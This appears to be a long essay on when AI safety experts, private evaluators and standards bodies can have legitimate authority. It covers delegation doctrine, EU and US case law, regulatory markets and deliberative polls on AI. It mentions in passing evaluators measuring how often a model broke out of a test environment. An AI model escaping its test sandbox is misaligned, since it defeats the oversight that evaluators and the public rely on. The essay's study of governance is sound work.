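Suppose the hospital's IT manager makes the right security decision 60% of the time on his own. He can also take advice from a real expert, who is right 80% of the time, or an impostor, who is right 20% of the time. If he can pick the real expert 90% of the time, following his choice will make him right 74% of the time. If he can only guess which one is real, the figure falls to 50%, and he should ignore them both. He benefits only if he picks the real expert more than two-thirds of the time.

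Political authority also requires that most people in the country have reason to follow the same expert. This is possible for some skills. People who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and people who disagree about medicine can see that one doctor's patients recover more often. But people can check someone's record of moral judgements only against their own. Someone who thinks preventing human extinction outweighs almost everything else will choose different experts from someone who worries most about injustice to people alive today. Each may have found a good adviser, but neither adviser would have authority over the whole country.

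Viehoff thinks that obeying the right experts without knowing why, as children often obey their parents, would go wrong in politics. Suppose the public learned to obey anyone with a certain safety certificate, without understanding what the certificate was meant to show. Ambitious people would have a reason to get the certificate without learning the skills, and the public could not tell when to stop obeying.

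Viehoff's argument depends on how much people disagree about morality, so it is weaker where they have already settled the moral question. He allows that a chief scientist may have authority over how citizens limit the spread of a disease if they have a democratically imposed duty to limit it and following her is the best way to do so. An AI panel could have similar authority if a legislature had already decided what harms the panel should prevent and how much risk to tolerate.

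He also distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from appointing experts to a position that people already have reason to obey. The American commissioners who set the nuclear safety goals got their authority from their appointment. Their knowledge was a good reason to choose them, but less knowledgeable people would have had the same authority if the Senate had confirmed them instead, and a brilliant physicist outside the commission would have had none.

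This makes much of the quarrel between experts and voters unnecessary. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, complains that both sides tend to argue about a "straw man", a society run by experts alone. He quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who says the useful comparison is between a democracy and an oligarchy that both employ competent experts. An elected government can employ all nine members of the AI panel and keep the power to dismiss them.

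### Citizens choose the aims

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a way to combine expertise with political equality in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012). His view can be put as an argument:

1. Citizens have an equal right to choose the aims of their society.
2. Choosing good means to those aims often takes knowledge that most citizens don't have.
3. Experts who faithfully pursue the citizens' aims don't take that choice away from them.
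4. So citizens should choose the aims, and experts should work out the means.

In AI, citizens might decide through their representatives that no model may add more than a certain risk of mass death, and that poor countries should get access to the technology's medical benefits. The panel would then decide which tests and safeguards could achieve these goals. Experts would also rule out proposals that rest on false beliefs about how models work.

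The usual objection is that means and aims can't be fully separated. The panel might be able to meet the same risk limit either by allowing a model to be sold only to large companies or by requiring that everything its users type be monitored. Large companies would benefit from the first policy, while everyone would lose some privacy under the second. Citizens who had set only the risk limit would not have said which policy they preferred. People also revise their aims when they learn what achieving them would involve. Voters might demand a very low risk and then change their minds on hearing that it would delay a cancer treatment by five years.

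Holst and Molander defend the distinction between facts and values with the example of a toxic chemical. Officials need values to decide which effects to count, whether it matters who suffers them, and how many studies are enough to establish that the chemical is harmful. Once they have answered those questions, measuring the effects is a fairly technical job for scientists. The two are often entangled, but that doesn't mean nobody can ever tell facts from values.

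That is a good defence, provided the scientists can recognise a choice that belongs to someone else and send it back. The AI panel could publish both ways of meeting the risk limit, explain who would lose from each, and ask the legislature to choose. It couldn't do this for every small decision in a long evaluation. Christiano relies partly on people between experts and citizens, such as politicians and interest groups, to understand enough of the science to notice when experts slip in their own aims. AI still has few such people, and many of them used to work for the companies.

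### The problem with blind deference

Cristina Lafont thinks political theorists are too quick to let someone else do the citizens' thinking. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to arrangements that expect people to defer blindly, meaning that they must accept a decision they have no way to examine or challenge. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they must obey as ones they could endorse.
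2. People who have to defer blindly can't do this, however good the decisions are.
3. So blind deference is incompatible with self-government.

She also has a practical worry that a wise policy may fail if the people who have to carry it out were never persuaded of it. For example, an AI panel might correctly conclude that hospitals should stop using a popular model, but staff who don't believe in the danger may keep using it on their own phones.

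Her argument counts against experts, but it would also count against a mini-public, a group of citizens usually chosen by lot, if everyone else had to accept its verdict without question. A randomly chosen citizen who has heard two weeks of evidence no longer thinks quite like her neighbours, and they had no say in her decision.

Nobody could live without deferring to experts. Holst and Molander argue that even the most democratic modern society depends on experts whose work most people can't check. But much of this deference isn't blind. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, but they know that investigators publish reports on crashes and that a legislature can change the rules, so they can find out if the system is failing them.

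People can also judge experts indirectly. Holst and Molander describe several signs proposed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, including how well an expert answers objections, whether other experts agree, how accurate her past judgements were, and what interests or biases she has. Agreement is good evidence only if the other experts reached their views independently.

These signs are hard to apply to the worst dangers of AI. No evaluator has a long record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Many leading experts also know one another, read the same papers and rely on the same companies for access, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. It is easier to judge their narrower claims, such as whether a model could break into a particular computer.

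Moore thinks people can go further and engage with what the experts say. Someone can learn enough of a field's language to ask good questions without being able to do the experiments. This takes effort, and how well ordinary citizens do it is an empirical question. But Lafont's objection is much weaker if the AI panel has to publish its reasons in a form an informed outsider could challenge. It would still apply to a panel that kept its reasons secret, even if its decisions were excellent.

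### Results, participation and procedure

Political scientists who study the European Union have useful terms for what expert bodies can and can't offer. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished output legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems well, from input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what people want. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, accountable and competent.

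An expert body can best justify its authority through its results. If the AI panel prevented serious accidents without blocking much useful technology, people would have a reason to support it. But success would be hard to demonstrate. Ten years without a catastrophe could mean that the panel had worked, or that the models were never that dangerous. The drawbacks of its restrictions, however, would be visible from the start.

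A panel can also offer a good procedure. The European Commission, which has no direct mandate from voters, relies heavily on expertise for its legitimacy. Under its rules, as Holst and Molander describe them, expert advisers should make clear what evidence they used, what remains uncertain and where opinions differ. The Commission can exclude an adviser with a conflict of interest. An AI standards body could adopt similar rules without waiting for a law, though Holst and Molander warn that practice may fall short of the rules.

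Legitimacy through participation is the hardest kind for experts to provide by themselves. A panel can invite comments, but the people who respond may not be typical of the public, and the panel can ignore what they say. It usually has to get this kind of legitimacy from an elected body that gives it a task and can take the task away.

Schmidt thought that strong results might make up for weak participation, or the reverse, but that a good procedure couldn't make up for the lack of either. A corrupt or secretive procedure could still damage confidence in both. This is a problem for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Even if it adopts good rules on openness, it will have no results to show at first, and voters will have had no say in its creation.

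### Expert in what?

AI affects jobs, schools, medicine and the law, and skill in training a model doesn't make anyone an expert on those. Yet people usually assume that the experts on AI risk are those who build or test AI models. Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that US officials have relied too heavily on such people. At the time, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

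His best example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide AI researchers with computing power and data. The worry was that high costs kept everyone except large technology companies from innovating, and whether they did is largely a question for economists. But Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be experts in AI or related fields. Their 104-page final report described in great detail how the service would run, but included only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve.

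Mittelsteadt also claims that the cost of computing is usually not much of a barrier, so the task force was solving a problem that hardly existed. This is hard to believe of frontier models, which can cost more than a billion dollars to train, though it may be true of the smaller projects that most researchers work on. His main point is that a panel can't be relied on to choose the right solution if it never examines whether the problem exists, and that doesn't depend on whether he is right about cost.

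A decision to release an AI model can involve just as many fields. A security researcher can estimate whether the model would help criminals break into a hospital's network. Someone who has run an emergency department knows better what happens to patients when the network goes down. Pharmacologists can say how much sooner a drug might arrive, and lawyers can say whether injured patients could get compensation.

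People without formal qualifications hold some of the relevant knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. Moore describes how experts from Britain's agriculture ministry failed to recognise what the local farmers knew about the problem. A nurse who has worked through a cyberattack might know which backup procedures fail in practice.

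Adding these people to the AI panel would improve its predictions, but it wouldn't give the panel the right to decide. The security researcher might want to delay a model that the pharmacologist wants to release at once, even if they agreed on all the facts. The outcome of a majority vote would depend on how many people from each field had been invited, and the experts couldn't use their knowledge of those fields to determine what that number should be.

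### The case against democratising AI

If experts have no right to decide, it might seem to follow that the public should take part in many more decisions about AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He has five objections to wider and deeper participation:

- Many uses of AI don't need the kind of democratic justification that state power needs.
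- Participation would often duplicate what legislatures, agencies and courts already do.
- It takes time and money, which can produce new injustices.
- It can be short-sighted, because people focus on the AI system and overlook the larger moral problem.
- It isn't the right kind of response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

The first objection is convincing for a music app, which gives nobody any new duties, but less convincing for a frontier model that criminals could use against a hospital. Although the company gives the patients no orders, it exposes them to a danger they can't refuse, and they can reasonably expect some public body to have approved it.

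Whether public participation is redundant depends on whether existing institutions work. In the United States, the White House accord has no legal force and companies still decide for themselves whether to release a model, so there is no official decision for a public hearing to duplicate.

Himmelreich is more convincing about the burden of participation. People with two jobs and small children are unlikely to attend a six-hour meeting on model evaluations, but industry lobbyists will attend as part of their job. Paying participants and choosing them by lot can reduce this problem, but asking the public about every model update would still waste a great deal of time.

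He is also right that a narrow focus can mislead. People who meet to discuss whether a child-protection agency's software is accurate may never discuss whether the agency removes too many children from poor families. His last objection also holds here, because giving the public a say over the software would leave that injustice in place.

None of this supports leaving the decision to companies or private experts. Himmelreich wants to make AI governance more democratic by improving the public agencies that carry out collective decisions. He would prefer a well-run regulator with elected supervisors to a mass meeting or an industry panel.

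### When the government won't act

Experts have their best claim to act on their own when a disaster is close and the government is doing nothing about it. The argument can be stated like this:

1. If the authorities can't or won't prevent a grave harm, anyone may take reasonable steps to stop it, provided the steps do much less damage than the harm would.
2. An AI system is about to cause a grave harm.
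3. The government can't or won't stop it.
4. AI experts can, by taking such steps.
5. So the experts may act.

The first premise, that people may act without a democratic mandate to prevent grave harm, is hard to deny. A neighbour who smells smoke may break down your door without permission to put out a fire. The worse the harm, the more damage she may do to prevent it. If an AI system were about to kill millions of people, it would be plainly wrong to make the only people who could stop it wait for official approval.

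But a permissible act, one that isn't wrong to do, is not authoritative unless it also gives other people a duty to obey. Your neighbour may break down your door during a fire, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what kind of stove you buy afterwards.

Much of what AI experts might do in an emergency needs no authority over anyone else. A company can stop training its own model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can warn the public, and if the danger is serious enough, they may be justified in breaking a confidentiality agreement to do so. Stopping a rival company's model is different because it imposes the experts' judgement on people who haven't accepted it. Even that might be permissible in an extreme case, but the rival would have no standing duty to follow the experts' instructions, and the experts would still have to answer for any damage they did.

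An emergency can give an expert authority over other people. If someone falls ill on a plane, a doctor on board has some authority over the other passengers, because they already have a duty to help, her skill is easy to recognise and there is no time to look for anyone else. A security expert who finds an AI agent spreading through a hospital's network might be in the same position when she tells the staff to unplug their computers. Her authority would cover only what is needed to protect the patients, and would last only until the danger has passed.

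Estlund's theory could support a broader claim. He believes that an authority can bind people who never accepted it if it would have been wrong for them to refuse their consent. Supporters of the AI panel could say that when humanity's survival is at stake, it would be wrong to refuse consent to the people best able to protect it. This is probably the best argument for turning permission into authority. But it needs more than a real danger, because on Estlund's account everyone with a reasonable point of view must also be able to see that the arrangement tends to make good decisions. Informed people still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and about whether a panel of safety experts would reduce the risk or merely slow down useful research.

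Mistakes are another reason for caution. Suppose ten expert groups watch for emergencies, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must stop a harmless model. If their errors are independent and any one group can act alone, the chance that at least one stops the model is about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The groups could reduce it by comparing their evidence before acting, but they may not have time in an emergency.

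The third premise can also hide a disagreement between the experts and the government. A government may not act because it is slow, or because it has considered the evidence and decided that the risk is worth taking. In the second case, experts who step in are overruling the government, and they need a much stronger justification than if it were only slow.

They might reply that an elected government has no right to risk the lives of foreigners and future generations, who can't vote for it. That is a serious objection to the government's decision, but it also applies to the nine experts, since those people didn't choose them either.

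## When may a democracy hand a decision to outside experts?

Outside emergencies, experts usually have power over other people because a government gave it to them. Central banks set interest rates, for example, and medicines agencies decide which drugs companies may sell. This is called delegation, where a body with public authority transfers a defined decision to another body on terms it can enforce and revoke.

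In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave two reasons why elected governments delegate decisions. One is expertise, since few legislators have the time or training to judge a drug trial. The other is credibility. A government might promise to block any AI model that fails a safety test, then face a failing model from a popular national company six months before an election. If companies expect the government to give in, they will spend less on passing the test. The promise is easier to believe if the decision belongs to unelected officials whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

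Expertise alone is a weak reason to hand over a decision, because a minister who doesn't understand AI can hire advisers and still decide for herself. But advisers can't make her commitments credible, because she can ignore their advice.

Majone thought independent bodies were suited to policies that make society as a whole better off, and that elected politicians should decide when to take from one group to benefit another. Many AI decisions do both. Delaying a model may prevent cyberattacks on hospitals but make other patients wait longer for a drug.

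### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worked out a more detailed test in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would protect an agency from day-to-day politics only if this solved a problem of credibility and met several other conditions, including these four:

1. The legislature can state the agency's goal clearly enough to monitor it.
2. The public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
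3. The agency won't have to make large choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.
4. Elected politicians are able to oversee the agency.

Suppose a legislature wants to limit the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons. It could ask experts to measure how much a model helps, certify that a model meets a legal limit, or set the limit.

Measurement has the clearest goal. The legislature can ask how much more often people complete a list of laboratory tasks with an AI model than without it. Certification has a clear goal only if the law also sets the limit, the baseline and how confident the certifier must be. An instruction to choose a limit that keeps the public "reasonably safe" states almost no goal, because it leaves the experts to decide what is reasonable.

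Almost everyone wants accurate tests and wants to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, but the public has never settled how much medical research it would give up to make an attack slightly less likely. A certifier doesn't need to know this if the legislature has already chosen the limit. Experts who chose the limit themselves would have to guess what the public wants or rely on their own preferences.

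Tucker's condition about values and distribution doesn't rule out decisions with large effects. Refusing a certificate could cost a company billions of dollars, but a certifier who applies a precise rule isn't choosing who should lose the money. Whoever sets the limit does choose between people who would benefit from the model and people who might die in an attack. Evaluators make smaller choices, such as which tasks to test, and the legislature can require them to publish those choices.

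Measurement is also the easiest task to oversee, because a second laboratory can repeat the tests. The legislature can check certifiers by re-examining a random sample of their work, as the colleges did in Gujarat, but it would struggle to tell whether experts had chosen a good limit. Even if the annual chance of a disastrous attack were one in 1,000, there would be about a 95% chance of 50 years without one, so such a record wouldn't show that the limit was strict enough.

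By these conditions, a legislature can delegate measurement, and can delegate certification once it has written a precise standard, but it should choose the acceptable level of risk itself. The American nuclear safety goals challenge this conclusion, because Congress had told the NRC to provide "adequate protection" and left the commissioners to choose the numbers. Congress might have chosen worse numbers or none. But the commissioners were public officials, unlike the members of a private panel. If legislators made the final choice, experts could still draft several possible limits and estimate what each would prevent and cost.

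### American limits on private power

Tucker was writing about public agencies, but most AI evaluators are private. In the United States, Congress may give a public agency wide discretion if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and the Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as a requirement that prices be "fair and equitable". A private body, however, may only assist a federal agency that supervises it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

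The rule goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners, then imposed the results on smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave companies power over their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers could only propose prices and rules, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

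If Congress made SAFA's standards binding without further approval, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in much the same position as the large coal producers in 1936. Congress could avoid the problem by giving a federal agency the power to rewrite the standards.

The agency doesn't have to use that power often. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates figures that the Federal Communications Commission uses to set charges on telecoms companies. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the figures. The court said it was enough that they couldn't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". This may be a sensible rule for judges, who can't easily measure how carefully an agency reviews a decision, but it's a poor guide to whether the public is in control, since the FAA also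 had the final say over the 737 MAX.

Horse racing has produced the most important recent cases. In 2020 Congress authorised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with oversight from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the authority's judgement. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled this arrangement unconstitutional, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the authority's rules.

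That settled the argument about rulemaking, but not about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, search premises, impose fines and go to court without asking the FTC first. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider an earlier ruling, the Fifth Circuit again held that these powers were unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). The Sixth Circuit disagrees. It considers the authority sufficiently subordinate to the FTC because an administrative judge and the FTC can review its penalties, and the FTC could write a rule requiring it to get permission before acting.

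Texas, which joined the case against the authority, told the Supreme Court that the authority had issued more than 2,000 enforcement rulings on racetrack safety and taken more than 375 actions over doping and medication. According to the filing, which SCOTUSblog quoted, an administrative judge had reviewed penalties in just 13 cases. These figures suggest that the private body's decision is usually the last one, but they don't show that review was unavailable, because many people may have accepted a fair penalty. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026.

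*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* arose when FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation supervised by the SEC, tried to expel the firm Alpine through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the firm had the chance of a full SEC review, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. The judges all agreed on this narrow point but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. A district judge dismissed the firm's remaining lawsuit in April 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine could still take a claim about jury trials straight to an appeals court.

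Under these rulings, a private evaluator could test AI models for a federal agency and recommend rules to it. Letting the evaluator block a model's release on its own would be much riskier legally, because a company could lose months of sales before any official looked at the case. But nobody can fully undo the release of a dangerous model. An agency could deal with both problems by promising to confirm or cancel the evaluator's order within a few days, though the agency would need its own experts to do so.

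### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

European law has a similar rule, which comes from a 1958 case. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the European Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

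The court said that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could check their use against objective criteria. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because the private bodies would then be making its policy choices. It also couldn't exempt them from its own duties, such as giving reasons for decisions. In 2014 the court applied the doctrine more flexibly to a public agency. It upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, because the law set conditions on the power's use and courts could review it.

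Meroni leads to nearly the same result as Tucker's conditions. The Commission could pay a private laboratory to measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but it probably couldn't let the laboratory decide how many attacks Europeans should tolerate.

### Experts with a public mandate

The EU's AI Act creates an expert body and makes clear which public institution delegates to it. The Commission chooses a scientific panel of up to 60 people for their scientific or technical knowledge, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of AI providers, take no instructions from anyone and publish a declaration of their interests.

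The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

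An alert doesn't bind the company, so the panel is well within the limits set by Meroni. The Commission can ignore a good alert, but it would then be responsible for a choice it had the power to make. Recruitment may be the larger practical problem, because the independence rules exclude many people who recently built the most advanced models.

Private standards bodies have a less visible but possibly more influential role. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and subject to human oversight. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that specify these requirements in technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a "harmonised standard", companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. They may prove compliance in other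 ways, but this is usually more expensive and less certain.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Companies have useful knowledge of their products, and their employees don't always vote as a bloc. But companies can pay someone to attend meetings for years, and few charities can.

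In *Regulatory Markets*, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) say that leaving AI standards to private bodies creates a democratic deficit, and they don't think opening the committees to more people would solve it. Private standards bodies began with matters such as screw threads and steel rails. In 1836 a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. The public had little need to supervise this work because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but there is no such agreement about what makes an algorithm biased. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. In 2024 the EU's top court ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

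A technical standard can settle a dispute about values by setting numerical thresholds. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Engineers can measure both rates, but deciding which political questions belong on each list requires a judgment about values.

Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, accuses the EU of leaving AI policy to technical experts and industry lobbyists. His main example is a Dutch scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud and illegally took nationality into account. The authorities ordered one single mother to repay €30,000, and she ended up relying on food banks. The scandal is weak evidence against the committees that write standards for the AI Act, because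 a public authority was responsible and the Act didn't yet exist. It does show why people who might be flagged by an algorithm should have some say in how many false accusations are too many. An elected parliament and national governments set the Act's broad requirements, so the charge of rule by experts is most convincing where those requirements are so vague that a committee has to make the real choice.

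### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield proposed another way to divide the work in 2019 and developed it in their 2026 paper. It has five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one and switch later.
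4. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods, but all of them have to achieve the required outcome.
5. The government audits the results, and can suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Under the proposal, elected governments would choose the public's goals, which private companies have no right to do, and private companies would invent tests for new AI models, which governments are bad at. This division is fairly clear for self-driving cars, because officials can count accidents and compare one regulator's clients with another's.

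The case for handing decisions to experts is much less clear for rare catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological toxins. The government would at first license testers under the general principle that their work "warrants high confidence" that attackers couldn't misuse the model in this way. An expert group would decide what counts as high confidence, which is a choice about how much risk of error to accept. Giving that choice to a public group is better than leaving it to a company, but the arrangement would fail Tucker's first and third conditions unless the legislature set a number for the acceptable risk or voted on the one the group proposed.

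One objection is that AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as drivers appear to do with emissions tests. Hadfield and Clark admit the danger and mention the rating agencies and Boeing as warnings. They reply that regulators will lose their licences if they let clients cheat. They also think that five or ten regulators are easier to supervise than 1,000 AI companies, and that regulators will have a reason to report rivals that win business by being lax.

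This reply works only if the government can detect poor work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds this with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see how hard it is trying before they decide whether to be careful. Good tests cost more, so without the right incentives every regulator prefers bad ones.

Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches can discourage it from investing in good tests. Suppose good tests cost $1 million and the bounty is $3 million. If the tests are good enough to scare companies into behaving safely, the regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million. It then does better to stop investing, and the companies become careless again.

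Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In a simplified version with the same numbers, a good regulator earns $3 million and spends $1 million, for a profit of $2 million. A bad one spends nothing but loses its payment whenever the government discovers a miss. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the good regulator does better when:

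*3 − 1 > 3 × (1 − q)*

This holds when *q*, the chance that a bad regulator is caught, is more than a third. The government therefore needs experts of its own to catch bad regulators often enough. Paying regulators more would lower the required chance.

The model is a guide to incentives rather than evidence about real regulators. It also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with two or three developers might not support enough competing regulators. The threat to withdraw a regulator's licence would also be less believable there, because the government might have nobody else to do the work.

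*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set standards for AI companies that opt in. Companies that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models, unless the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could withdraw a private body's licence for negligence.

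By passing this plan, a legislature would publicly delegate a task and so avoid one of the problems with purely private oversight. But the private bodies would write the safety standards, and people harmed by a customer's misuse would lose the right to sue a certified developer. A hospital patient could then bear the losses from an attack because a private body had judged the company careful enough. The legislature might reasonably accept that to encourage companies to join, but it would need to set the minimum standard itself to meet Tucker's third condition.

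### When companies appoint their own reviewers

No legislature has given METR or Faculty a task. When OpenAI or Anthropic brings in a reviewer, it uses the same freedom as any company that hires a consultant. It asks for advice and may share some of its power over the product. Even if it promised not to release a model without the reviewer's consent, it would only be delegating a business decision, because it never had the authority to decide on the public's behalf how much risk a hospital's patients should bear.

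When a legislature does nothing, it leaves a company free to act but doesn't give it a goal, limit its discretion or arrange to check the results. This holds even if Congress knows what the companies are doing and has chosen not to stop them, which a defender of the companies might call consent. The White House accord doesn't change this, since it calls for companies to hire auditors but doesn't give those auditors any public decision to make.

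A release can be legitimate without a public mandate, because general laws on negligence and product safety still apply to companies. The case for a mandate is stronger when the possible harm is so great that a lawsuit afterwards would do little to help the victims.

Companies also have the credibility problem that Majone saw in governments. An AI company may sincerely promise to put safety first, then find that a competitor is about to release a better model. A reviewer it can dismiss won't make the promise much more believable. A multi-year contract that guaranteed the reviewer's right to publish and to veto releases would be a real improvement. But a patient who thought the reviewer had accepted too much risk would still have no official to complain to and no representative who could change the terms.

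Reviewers don't need a public mandate to measure things and publish the results, any more than a university scientist does. METR can report how often a model broke out of a test environment and how confident it is in the figure. If it also certified that the model was safe enough to release, it would need to say whose risk limit it had used, which at present would be either the company's or its own.

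## Can the public judge these questions, and what happened when it was asked?

An evaluator would have to find out the public's risk limit before applying it. She could ask people, but critics of democracy have long doubted that the answers would be useful. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that citizens respond to simplified pictures of a world that most of them never see first-hand. He wanted independent experts to establish the facts and report them to officials rather than to every citizen.

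Economists later explained why people stay uninformed. Suppose a bad AI policy would cost a voter $10,000, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the bad policy costs her a tenth of a cent on average, so a weekend of study isn't worth it. She would research a used car more carefully, because her choice decides which car she gets.

Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that uninformed voters' mistakes don't mostly cancel out, because they lean in one direction. Suppose that 10,000 people in an electorate of 100,000 know the right answer to a yes-or-no question. If the rest guess at random, about 55,000 people vote correctly, but if 60% of the rest choose the wrong answer, only 46,000 do. Caplan compared the public's beliefs about economics with those of economists and concluded that the public is biased, for instance towards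 underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. People may find such beliefs comforting, and holding them does an individual voter almost no harm.

Public opinion about AI could have the same problem. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes how exaggerated threats and unrealistic optimism both distort public understanding. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about AI. But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he probably knows more about trucking than most AI researchers do.

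Voter ignorance is a strong argument against asking an unprepared electorate how often a model fails. It is a weaker argument against asking people what they would give up to make failures rarer, because experts have no special knowledge of that. People's incentive to inform themselves also depends on the setting. Someone who is paid to attend a discussion group of 15, and expects the others to ask for her reasons, has much more reason to read the briefing than one of 150 million voters.

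### What happens when people have time to learn

In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend. This was a deliberative poll, which measures the opinions of a representative sample before and after its members study and discuss an issue. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts on five subjects, including immigration and health care. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same poll questions without attending.

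Fishkin and colleagues' *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reported large changes in participants' opinions after a weekend of deliberation. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some ambitious proposals from the left. The share of all participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60%. Opinions in the comparison group changed much less.

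A follow-up about a year later found that participants still differed from the comparison group in how they voted and how engaged they were in politics. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but people can stay interested in politics and still return to their old opinions on particular policies.

Critics have other good objections. People willing to spend a weekend discussing policy with strangers may be more open-minded than people who refuse, even if the two groups match on age, race and party. The comparison group neither read the materials nor joined the discussions, so the study can't show which changed people's minds. The participants' move towards the centre also doesn't show that centrist positions were right.

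The design of the discussion matters a great deal. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives in Colorado Springs to discuss three issues, including climate change, in like-minded groups. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. An AI company that invited only enthusiastic customers to discuss a new model could expect them to become more enthusiastic.

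Fishkin's experiment shows that ordinary people can change their minds substantially when they have time, information and a chance to talk with people who disagree. This answers the part of the ignorance argument based on weak incentives. It doesn't show that the participants could spot a subtle flaw in a briefing, and an AI company would often know much more than whoever wrote the briefing.

### What AI companies asked the public

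In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. They recruited people to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened for some familiarity with AI. The participants proposed 1,127 principles and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform for finding statements that groups with different opinions agree on.

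The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small model on each. The two did about equally well on language and maths tests, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. This was an unusually direct use of public input, since the participants' words went into training a working model.

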